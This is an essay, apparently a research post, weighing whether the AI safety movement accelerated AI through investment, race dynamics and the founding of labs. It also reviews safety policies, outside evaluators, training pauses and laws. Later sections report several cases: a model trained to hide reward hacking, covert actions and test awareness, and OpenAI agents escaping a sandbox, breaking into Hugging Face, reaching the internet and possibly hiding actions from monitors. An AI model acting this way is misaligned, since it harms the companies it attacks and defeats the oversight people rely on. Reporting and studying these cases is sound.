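Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of this. Epoch AI has also estimated that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles roughly every two and a half years, or fourfold in five years. The remaining factor of more than 300 must come mainly from companies spending more, running their chips for longer and using them better.

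These figures bear on the dispute between Karen Hao, who thinks only OpenAI could have set off the race to build enormous models, and Ngo, who replies that computing was getting cheaper anyway. By these figures, falling costs account for only two of the ten or so doublings every five years. The rest required someone to spend more, and people from the movement helped persuade OpenAI to do so. But companies had been making such decisions since 2010, mostly without the movement's help.

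### How months become years

A simple calculation shows how much extra investment is worth. As an illustration, suppose that effective investment in AI, meaning spending adjusted for better chips and methods, triples every year. Suppose also that the movement raised it by 30% and that the increase lasted, so that investment was always 30% higher than it would otherwise have been. Any given level then arrives earlier by

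ln 1.3 / ln 3 ≈ 0.24 years,

or just under three months.

The estimated speed-up depends heavily on how fast investment is growing anyway, because the faster it grows, the sooner everyone else makes up for an extra contribution. If investment grows by half each year, the same 30% speeds things up by nearly eight months. If it grows twelvefold each year, which is roughly what Epoch AI's figures for computing and for better algorithms imply together, the speed-up is less than six weeks.

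The increase also has to last. Suppose instead that investment is 30% higher for a single year and then returns to its old path, and that progress depends on the total invested so far. A level of progress that the industry reaches at the end of that year arrives two months early, but one it reaches four years later arrives only about 20 hours early.

The same formula, used in reverse, gives the lasting increase in industry-wide investment that would produce each published estimate, again assuming that investment triples every year.

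| Who made the estimate | What would have been missing | Speed-up | Investment multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 1.02–1.09 |
| Oliver Habryka | ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 1.2–1.4 |
| Karnofsky's critic on LessWrong | Anthropic, over about nine months | 3–5 months | 1.3–1.6 |
| Ryan | People with effective altruist motives at OpenAI | 6 months–3 years | 1.7–27 |

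The first three estimates could conceivably be effects of investment. Habryka's $10 billion implied an extra 2–5%, which the formula converts to about one to two weeks, the same result Christiano got. But it is very hard to believe that one group of OpenAI employees multiplied the whole industry's effective investment by 27. If Ryan's upper figure is right, they must have affected progress in some other way.

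The AI safety movement could have accelerated AI development by raising the rate at which investment grows. If investment triples every year instead of growing two and a half times, it reaches in five years a level that would otherwise have taken six, and in ten years a level that would have taken twelve. Karnofsky could not see this kind of compounding in Anthropic's case, and he was right that an early launch does not by itself produce it. Evidence that scaling works could produce it, if it persuaded companies to keep increasing their budgets faster for years. Epoch AI's trend has been steady since 2010, which is evidence against a large change of this kind, although growth might have slowed if nobody had shown that larger models were worth the money.

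The other possibility is that OpenAI's staff supplied something for which everyone else would have had to wait. Take a second illustration. A lab makes an advance, and there is a 70% chance that a substitute would have made it one year later and a 30% chance that this would have taken four years. The lab's expected lead over the substitute is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 years.

Almost two-thirds of that comes from the less likely case. If the chance of a four-year wait is only 10%, the expected lead falls to 1.3 years. So people who agree that somebody would probably have caught up within a year can still disagree widely about the expected lead, because they disagree about how likely a long wait was.

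The lab's advance moves the frontier of AI forward by the full 1.9 years only if all further progress depended on it. Suppose that the next step also needs chips that will not exist until two years after the lab's success. A substitute who is one year behind the lab then causes no delay, because the chips are still a year away, but one who is four years behind delays the next step by two years. Since the four-year case has a probability of 0.3, the expected speed-up is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 years, or about seven months.

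A four-year wait for GPT-3 looks unlikely, since Microsoft already had a model a tenth of its size three months before OpenAI announced it. If the chance of such a wait is 10% and chips are delayed by the same two years, the expected speed-up is about ten weeks.

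## Earlier arrival, fiercer competition or a different leader

Landau-Taylor claims that people who fear AI "have only accelerated AI development". "Accelerated" can refer to three different effects, and the evidence for each varies from case to case. In the table below, "strong" means records from the time or several independent accounts support the effect, "moderate" means some direct evidence exists, and "weak" means the claim is mostly inference.

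| Case | Timeline acceleration | Race intensification | Change of leader | Likeliest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's first money | Moderate for reinforcement learning, weak for language models | Moderate, through rivals' reactions | Weak | The same founders a year or two later, or researchers at Google and universities |
| OpenAI's founding | Weak | Strong | Moderate, and only in hindsight | Google and DeepMind, with another challenger later |
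| Scaling of language models | Strong for GPT-3, weak for AGI | Strong | Strong | Google, Microsoft or Nvidia |
| RLHF and ChatGPT | Strong for chatbots, weak for AGI | Strong | Moderate | A chatbot trained by imitation, from OpenAI or Google |
| Anthropic | Weak | Strong | Moderate | A smaller Anthropic, or the same people still at OpenAI |
| Career advice | Weak, except for a few early researchers | Weak | Weak | The next candidate |
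| Warnings to founders and early investors | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Ordinary investors, once deep learning had taken off |
| Warnings to governments | Weak | Weak | Weak | Commercial motives and rivalry with China |

Of the three effects, fiercer competition has the best support, partly because it leaves better records. A company that reacts to a rival may raise salaries, move a launch date or discuss the threat in internal emails. Earlier arrival is harder to show, because there is no record of when GPT-3 would have appeared without the safety movement.

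The evidence for acceleration is strong only for particular products and gets weaker as the claims move towards AGI. Google is one of the most likely substitutes in each of the first four rows, so the movement's clearest effect on leadership was to help small new labs get ahead of Google. The rows also overlap. Fear of DeepMind led to OpenAI, and OpenAI's language models led to Anthropic, so adding up the effects would count some of them twice.

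### A model of the race

Two years before OpenAI existed, three members of the movement published an argument against creating such a lab. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) used game theory to work out how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity and ranges from 0 (teams don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster).

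Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, both know this, and e is 1. The weaker team can reach a score of 1.1 by dropping every precaution. The stronger team will fall behind if its safety level is above 0.4, the level at which its score is also 1.1. At that level, the chance of disaster is 60%. If a third team joins with a capability of 1.4, it does not win, but it cuts the leader's margin to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

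With the original two teams, lowering enmity to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster to 20%. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.8, because the runner-up would rather let a fairly safe rival win than win recklessly itself.

Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, with e at 1 and µ at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
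|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk also depends on µ, which measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. If µ doubles from 2 to 4, the risk for two fully informed teams drops from 42% to 23%.

The surprising result is that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing has a 1/n chance of winning. If it trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it also causes a disaster in an extra ε/n of cases, when it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

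s = µ / (e × n),

which for two teams in this example means complete safety. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones gamble because they have little to lose. Once they know each other's, a leader with a close rival has to gamble too.

There are exceptions. When hostility is low and cutting corners matters more than skill, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own strength. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own strength, a larger field can be slightly safer, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that did not need to cut corners.

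In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build. The scaling laws changed that by letting a lab estimate what its next system could do, and public test scores now show each lab roughly where its rivals stand. If Armstrong and colleagues' model is right, the scaling laws paper could have raised the danger even if it didn't make any result arrive sooner.

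### What the model leaves out

The model's scores determine which lab finishes first, but not when. If every lab is waiting for the same chips, a new lab makes the race more dangerous without changing the finish date. If skipping safety tests also saves months, the new lab also makes the finish date earlier.

Its teams also all want the same things, so none is inherently more careful than the others, though real labs may differ in this. Suppose an ordinary company would build AGI in 2034 with a 30% chance of disaster, and a more careful one would build it in 2032 with a 15% chance. The careful company is then the better leader despite getting there two years earlier, unless the ordinary one would have used those two years to halve its risk.

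In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, readers raised other gaps. One reader wanted to add a government regulator. Another objection was that developers need some safety just to make a product that works in the real world, which weakens the trade-off between safety and speed.

The most important omission is that teams choose once and can't respond to one another. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms respond to each other as they keep improving a technology. Each improvement carries some risk of a disaster that would ruin both. A firm can stop at any time and keep profiting from what it has already built. While the risk is low, each firm continues regardless of what its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each would rather stop, but only if the other stops too.

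If each firm can immediately see the other stop, both stop by a definite point, because whoever stops first at that point knows that the rival will notice and, with no one left to race, will prefer to stop too. If firms learn very slowly that a rival has stopped, then in some outcomes neither ever stops and disaster is certain. When each firm thinks its rival may well be the reckless kind that never stops, both race until disaster strikes.

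Armstrong and colleagues found a danger in knowing how strong a rival is. Fudenberg and Koh's result is compatible with that, because the benefit they found comes from knowing that a rival has stopped. It does change the policy implication, since a lab could in principle keep its progress private and still let inspectors confirm its pauses. Even this can backfire, because faster news of pauses also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

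Other research changes the teams' options or rewards. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. In its model, a country that races has an 85% chance of avoiding disaster. A disaster is worth 0, winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If two equal countries both hold back, each can expect 1 − W/2. If one could guarantee victory by racing, it could expect 0.85, so holding back is better whenever W is below 0.3. Someone who believes that the winner takes everything will still race, and warnings about AGI often encourage that belief.

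*Racing to the Precipice* implies that when each team knows only its own strength, weak teams take the most risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people playing a simplified race. Google's hurried response to ChatGPT also fits this pattern.

### Better leaders than the alternatives

Defenders of DeepMind and OpenAI argue that somebody was going to lead AI development, and that most other candidates cared less about safety. In the comments under *What just happened?*, one defender imagines that everyone worried about extinction had stayed out of AI development for the past 15 years. In that scenario, Google Brain, Facebook's AI lab, Nvidia and many university researchers would have carried on, more slowly and with less focus. When the danger became serious, no head of a leading lab would have said publicly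 that AI might kill everyone. People who took that warning to senators would have looked like outsiders, and the labs would have campaigned against them.

On this view, even someone who wants AI development to stop completely has good reason to be grateful to Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Some evidence supports this. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," and Amodei said he would prefer that as well, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The head of an ordinary software company would be very unlikely to say this in 2026 if none of the leading labs had ever treated the danger as real.

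But researchers at large companies might have become worried anyway once they saw impressive systems, and well-known scientists already knew the arguments. Google, the most likely substitute, was not obviously reckless either. It kept its chatbot from general release for a year and a half, though not necessarily out of caution, until competition from OpenAI pushed it to act.

The stronger reply is that rivalry between the careful labs cancelled the benefit of their caution. Hassabis and Amodei both said their willingness to pause depended on their competitors, several of which the movement had helped create. *Racing to the Precipice* recommends building trust and encouraging teams to merge, but most of the movement's labs began by splitting from an existing lab or in opposition to one.

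The founders' beliefs probably made this worse. People who think the first AGI will decide humanity's future have more reason than ordinary businesspeople to dread a rival's victory (a high value of e in the model). Elon Musk and his co-founders feared a dictatorship under Hassabis, who was also worried about AI. Two labs led by such people may be more dangerous together than either would be alone, even though both prefer a safe outcome.

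DeepMind alone, with a long lead, might therefore have been better than Google alone. The case for having both DeepMind and OpenAI is much weaker, because their concern for safety would have to outweigh the pressure each put on the other. Even a single lab would not have been safe, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a monopolist keeps developing AI until the risk outweighs the extra profit. Competition between two firms may push both further.

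The argument about leaders can also count against restraint, because it suggests that a careful lab should have started the boom itself. One reader of *What just happened?* thought that if Anthropic had released Claude before ChatGPT came out, his grandmother would now be using Claude and Anthropic would have far more influence over the public and politicians. Another reader wished Anthropic had done so.

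### Ngo's theory of pessimization

Richard Ngo thinks the cases have this kind of flexibility in common. He calls a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization", and his explanation has three parts.

Safety researchers justified their work by its marginal impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so a clever person can nearly always imagine a scenario in which the work they want to do is helpful.

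People also tended to believe the arguments that led to money, prestige and closeness to power. Ngo compares them to an investor who says the market is in a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts.

Finally, the community assumed good faith and disliked accusing powerful people of deceiving themselves or others. As a result, it never publicly settled which projects it supported and which only used its language.

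In the comments, Ngo describes how these habits could lead people to count almost any project as safety work. Some research tackles the hard parts of alignment directly. Christiano's work on human feedback was supposed to make such research possible later, and Amodei's larger models were supposed to make Christiano's work possible. Each step sounds reasonable, but people came to treat all of it as alignment research, whether or not it ever led to work on the hard parts.

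He does not consider safety researchers worse than other influential people. He thinks they are unusually earnest about their effect on the world, so he hopes they can learn from what happened.

*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* objects that ordinary mistakes explain most of Ngo's examples, and that studying those mistakes directly is more useful. The objection has some force, since any movement that tries something difficult will sometimes make matters worse. However, Ngo names specific causes, and a critic can accept those without adopting the term "pessimization".

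Commenters on *What just happened?* disagreed about how to judge whether the movement had pessimized its aim of advancing alignment faster than capabilities. One thought it plausible that it had, because alignment would be further along at today's level of capability if safety researchers had refused to work on capabilities. Another objected that pessimizing something should mean leaving it worse off than doing nothing would have. The objector argued that, by the first commenter's standard, effective altruists pessimized animal welfare whenever some of them worked on something else.

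Someone replied that the movement's change of aim was itself suspicious. People who had promised to advance alignment faster than capabilities later said that the important thing was to have people like themselves running powerful companies. Switching from one good cause to another does not usually make people rich and powerful. This argument gives more reason to distrust their judgement than to conclude that they did net harm.

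### Rival explanations

Some of the people Ngo criticizes may simply have disagreed with him. If AI systems will eventually do most of the research on alignment, as one commenter expects, then building capable systems sooner does less harm than Ngo supposes. Someone who believes this can work on capabilities without deceiving themselves. Outsiders need to know what people believed before they acted to tell honest disagreement from rationalization. Ngo therefore wants people to publish the beliefs behind their decisions, and to say so when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. He points out that no Anthropic employee has publicly resigned over the company's move to the frontier.

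Another explanation is that many in the movement were fascinated by AI. Much of the early community hoped that a friendly superintelligence would end ageing and death. One commenter contrasts the movement with AI ethics researchers, who also want money and status but generally dislike AI and have not accidentally made it more capable. The comparison is useful but imperfect, since most of those researchers doubted that AGI was near and had no reason to try building it.

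A commenter who knew Amodei when he was becoming interested in machine learning remembers him staying up late to code and remarking that he could be really good at it. His interest can be explained without an elaborate theory about marginal impact.

Selection could produce the same pattern even if most people reasoned honestly. Competitive fields tend to promote people who seek power, so lab leaders may not be typical of safety researchers.

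The broadest alternative to Ngo's theory is that commercial and technical forces drove AI development, and people from the movement happened to be available with the right skills. Cheaper computing, published designs and the prospect of profit made large language models attractive. This explains the years after ChatGPT well, when companies with no ties to the movement behaved much as its own labs did. It explains less well what happened in 2010, when few investors wanted anything to do with AGI, or in 2019, when OpenAI was more willing than its larger rivals to bet on scale.

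Ngo's theory also doesn't fit 2010 well. AGI had almost no prestige then, so prestige was not why Shane Legg and Jaan Tallinn took it up. Fear and fascination better explain the beginning, and money and status explain more of what happened after the labs became rich. Commercial forces can explain why somebody would eventually have built these systems, but not why people who thought the systems might kill everyone were so often among the first to build them.

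### People who held back

Some of the movement's members held back work that might have sped up AI, so they were not helpless in the face of commercial pressure. MIRI decided to keep its research private by default because the research might make AI more capable. An independent researcher known as Janus discovered chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, more than a year before it became popular. As Ngo understands it, she did not publicize the technique widely because she worried about speeding up AI. Another researcher pressed EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, to keep quiet about the same technique.

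The technique became popular anyway, as the commercial explanation would predict. The researcher who had urged silence at EleutherAI now doubts that silence made any difference and is not sure he would urge it again. At best, a few people's silence delayed a simple idea that others were likely to find. Silence might have achieved more with something expensive, such as GPT-3, which only a handful of organisations could have built.

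Ngo notes that the people who made these sacrifices were outsiders with few resources, which fits his claim about incentives. But outsiders had less to give up, since they could not have turned the ideas into products on the scale that a large lab could.

Departures from the labs are harder for Ngo to explain. A commenter pointed out that Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, both left OpenAI for a small organisation doing alignment theory, which is surprising if people mainly wanted prestige. Ngo replied that the rewards of working at a lab diminish after a few years, so leaving doesn't conflict much with his view. That may be true, but if his theory fits both staying and leaving, neither tests it well.

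The known cases of restraint come from people who eventually told somebody. Nobody can tell how many others noticed a shortcut and never mentioned it. One reader suggested that researchers publish a cryptographic fingerprint of an idea they are withholding, and reveal the idea once others have found it. Another had considered this but decided that proving he had a good version of an idea would take too much writing, and perhaps experiments.

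## What the movement contributed to safety research, company norms and law

The movement's benefits, like its harms, should be judged against what would have happened without it. If a company would have developed a safety method a year later for its own reasons, the movement deserves credit for the method arriving a year earlier. Credit is easier to establish for work that nobody could make money from than for work that also helps companies sell their products.

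### Research that companies might have done anyway

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, did much to establish it as a field. Even Ngo says in *What just happened?* that Olah's team was doing "very cool work" in the company's early years. He recalls that most machine learning researchers then firmly believed networks were black boxes.

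In March 2025 a group at Anthropic that included Sam Marks tested whether investigators could find a hidden aim in a language model. They trained the model to exploit flaws in the reward models that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. One invented flaw was that reward models rated recipes higher if they contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then examined the model without knowing its aim. Three discovered it by combining interpretability with tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, did not discover the aim.

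The investigators were looking for a flaw that their colleagues had planted, and interpretability was only one of their tools. Marks thinks many interpretability researchers consider their field unhealthy and full of "illusory progress". But companies now have commercial reasons to pay for this work, and they had few when Olah began it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire is now helping OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. The movement probably brought interpretability forward by several years, but companies would be paying for some of it by now without the movement.

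Dangerous-capability evaluations are more plausibly the movement's own contribution. They test whether a model could help someone commit serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological attack, or could escape its developers' control. METR began as a team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 before its release. That first test was limited, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the team's warning that a reliable judgement would require the final version of the model and a chance to train it further. By 2025 METR was reviewing Anthropic's assessment of its own risks, using unpublished documents and interviews with key employees.

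In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares and Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also said Anthropic had redacted a lot, partly so that rivals could not copy whatever was making its research faster.

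The British government's AI Security Institute does similar testing. In its first report on trends in frontier AI, published in December 2025, it said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But when it compared two models released six months apart, its experts needed about 40 times as long to get past the newer model's safeguards against biological misuse.

Even without the movement, companies would have tested their models for hacking ability, if only to protect themselves and reassure customers. They had much less reason to let outsiders publish unwelcome findings. Still, Accenture, an ordinary consulting firm, is now among Anthropic's evaluators, so a market for some outside testing might have developed anyway. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so a lack of money is less likely to be limiting its work.

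Alignment training is the hardest of the three to credit to the movement, because it makes products better. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, trained a model called o3 to consider, before acting, written rules against secretly working around its instructions. In their tests, the rate of such covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. Any company selling AI agents would want this result, since few customers will pay for an agent that deceives them.

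Ngo thinks much of what companies call safety is "brand safety", which prevents embarrassing answers. He also complains that the work on human feedback, which contributed a lot to ChatGPT, never led to the more ambitious methods, such as debate, that were supposed to follow. Instead, he says, Anthropic had AI systems do more and more of the checking.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with help from the Alignment Research Center's testing team. It based the policy on the safety levels of biology laboratories. As a model reached set levels of dangerous ability, Anthropic would have to meet stricter standards for protecting and releasing it. Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not meet those standards in time.

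Rivals soon adopted the format. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to produce similar frameworks. Companies would probably have written risk policies eventually, but no law required them in 2023, and the movement itself turned its worries into thresholds that companies could test for.

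The commitments weakened as competition grew. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause from version 3.0 of its policy. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pledge to pause is most useful when rivals are close, so this exception removed most of the pledge's value.

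The policy did change how Anthropic released models. In May 2025 the company added stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. But there is no public record that the pledge ever stopped a training run. Nine months after withdrawing the pledge, Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model.

### Outside evaluators inside the labs

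On 12 September 2026, after the lab employees' petition, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that the industry should slow down enough for safety work to catch up. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees', so they could check whether the company kept its promises. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

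Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had started receiving this access. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees can see almost everything except user data, legal matters and details of the models' design. Anthropic cannot forbid them to publish, but it can ask them to redact information in categories agreed in advance.

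METR may not be independent enough to serve as a check on AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties could not audit the company. This is a serious objection to treating METR as a regulator, but it is less damaging to METR's published findings, which outsiders can judge partly by whether they embarrass the company, as the November report did.

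OpenAI has kept its promise less fully. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and the evaluator Transluce. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, while Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks. Each group has a narrow subject, and Mowshowitz notes that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said it was retreating from Altman's pledge. Even so, the agreements give outsiders more access than before, and METR will be able to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

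### Did the 2026 pauses slow anything?

OpenAI announced its first pause in AI training on 18 August 2026. It had stopped reinforcement learning on models it meant to release, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs continued. A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment. The agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

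In September another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, it had AI agents attack its own defences, and they found several ways out. METR and Redwood Research separately reported weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

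Anthropic's delay was different because no incident prompted it. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment than it had at the time. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller experiments continued, which Amodei said would make up for some of the lost time.

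| Pause | What stopped | Length | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Over |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Over since 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Continues until January at the earliest |

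Each pause slowed the company that made it. On 30 November OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). The effect on the industry is smaller. If Anthropic is a month ahead and its rivals keep working, a six-week delay holds back the next advance by at most a month, because a rival would make it first. If Anthropic is not ahead, the delay may not hold back the frontier at all. If METR is right about Anthropic's pace, the company now does in three weeks what took it six weeks a year ago.

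Karnofsky's argument about early product launches also applies to delays. Delaying one model by six weeks does not delay AGI by six weeks, so if the movement discounts short accelerations, it must discount short pauses too.

The movement also deserves only part of the credit for the pauses. Almost any company would have paused to repair its defences after its agents attacked other businesses. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of the movement's influence, but the company may also have benefited from waiting. The Semafor editor Reed Albergotti argues that slowing down suits the labs because each new model costs more than the last. *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the Chinese version of the UA.News article, cites his argument and reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement.

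### Safety laws

Several laws now require companies to do what some had promised voluntarily. In 2024 California's legislature passed a strong bill, SB 1047, co-sponsored by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a milder successor, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. The sponsors of SB 53 included Encode and the Secure AI Project, two groups that campaign on AI safety.

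California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a company can weaken its plan if it publishes the change and explains why, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

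New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not. AI safety groups supported the bill. When Alex Bores, who helped write it, ran for Congress, technology investors paid for a campaign against him. Illinois legislators have worked on their own bill, SB 315.

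The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. They presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models that pose such risk must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute had pressed the EU to cover general-purpose models, which the first draft, from 2021, left out. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of Nick Bostrom's Oxford institute, helped lead the drafting of the code that explains how companies can comply.

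Without the movement, governments would still have regulated AI. The EU had begun before ChatGPT, and American states were passing laws about faked images and automated hiring. ChatGPT's success then made it much harder for the EU to leave language models out. But few legislators would have written rules about catastrophic risk so soon, and those rules borrow heavily from the companies' earlier safety policies. That influence may be the most durable result of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The rules make companies disclose more, but none of them limits how fast companies can develop AI.

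Amodei now wants a federal law to limit how companies use new AI models to develop more capable ones. According to UA.News, he proposes an initial waiting period of about 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve later models. For the first 14 days after training, a company could not use any new model for research to increase capabilities. Safety work would be exempt, though only to a limited extent during the longer period. He compares the rules to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

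Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing a cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, to be raised as safety methods improve. They did not say what the government should do to a company that broke the rule. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has accused Anthropic of scaring officials into writing rules that protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this because businesses usually capture regulation slowly and in private, while people are arguing about AI in public. Amodei's plan needs Congress to act, and it has not yet slowed anyone.

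### The symmetry argument

In a March 2026 thread, Habryka argued that anyone who counts the movement's harms broadly must count its benefits as broadly. He thought the movement's public record, and its role as a place people go to understand AI, might outweigh the harm from the acceleration.

Another participant in the thread argued more confidently that without the movement, AI would have arrived only a little later and the world would have faced it "more blindly". On this view, society would not have used the extra time well, because few people would have known what to prepare for.

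Habryka's rule is fair, but it doesn't determine the movement's net effect. Benefits, like harms, should count only if they wouldn't have happened without the movement, and some prominent scientists would have become worried on their own. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger after seeing how good language models had become. Those models influenced his warning more than the movement's twenty years of essays did. But the movement had arguments, organisations and trained staff ready when he and others raised the alarm.

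The rule also doesn't require anyone to treat the movement as a single project. Someone who helped set up METR did not thereby help train GPT-3. Habryka himself thinks recruiting is predictably bad when it sends people to places that reward them for building stronger AI or gaining power, and predictably good when it puts them where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. If he is right, a single total for the movement's effects would hide the distinction that donors most need.

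### Marks's defence of alignment work

Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, accepted some of Ngo's criticism. He said he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, so if those choices had made things worse, he should change his own work. But he thought Ngo had counted the commercial harm while assuming the benefits were close to zero.

In his view, today's models could be much worse. They are capable enough to cause a lot of havoc but mostly don't, and they write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor. They can also help with tasks that have no simple test of success, such as investigating an incident, whereas they might have been good only at increasing a number such as a bank balance. He thought safety research had contributed to at least some of this.

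He also thought alignment progress was bound to help commerce, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. A method's profitability therefore doesn't show that developing it was a mistake. He added that intelligence still matters more than alignment in competition between companies, because customers will pay for a very clever model even if it isn't very well aligned.

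Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than he expected, but he attributed most of this to luck. For example, language models may reason in words more because of how the technology developed than because of anyone's safety plan. Marks accepted that one must separate luck from useful work, but neither of them showed how much of the improvement came from luck and how much from useful work.

Another commenter raised a harder problem for Marks, whose comparison seems to assume that companies would sell unaligned models just as quickly. In practice, a company that cannot make a model behave cannot easily sell it, and without sales it has less money to build the next one. If so, safety research removed an obstacle that would have slowed everyone down. Whether it did depends on how badly a model can behave and still find buyers, and the hostile chatbot Microsoft released in 2023 suggests that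 companies will tolerate a fair amount of bad behavior.

Marks and Ngo also disagreed about where the work leads. Marks hopes that people can keep each generation of AI safe enough to help them make the next one safe. Ngo replied that nobody can reliably measure how close an AI system is to taking over, so the plan can seem to work until it fails. He compared the developers to a British governor of India, outnumbered and in control only while the population remains divided. His comparison is a warning rather than evidence, but he identifies the weak point in Marks's argument, since good behaviour by today's models may be weak evidence that much stronger ones will behave well.

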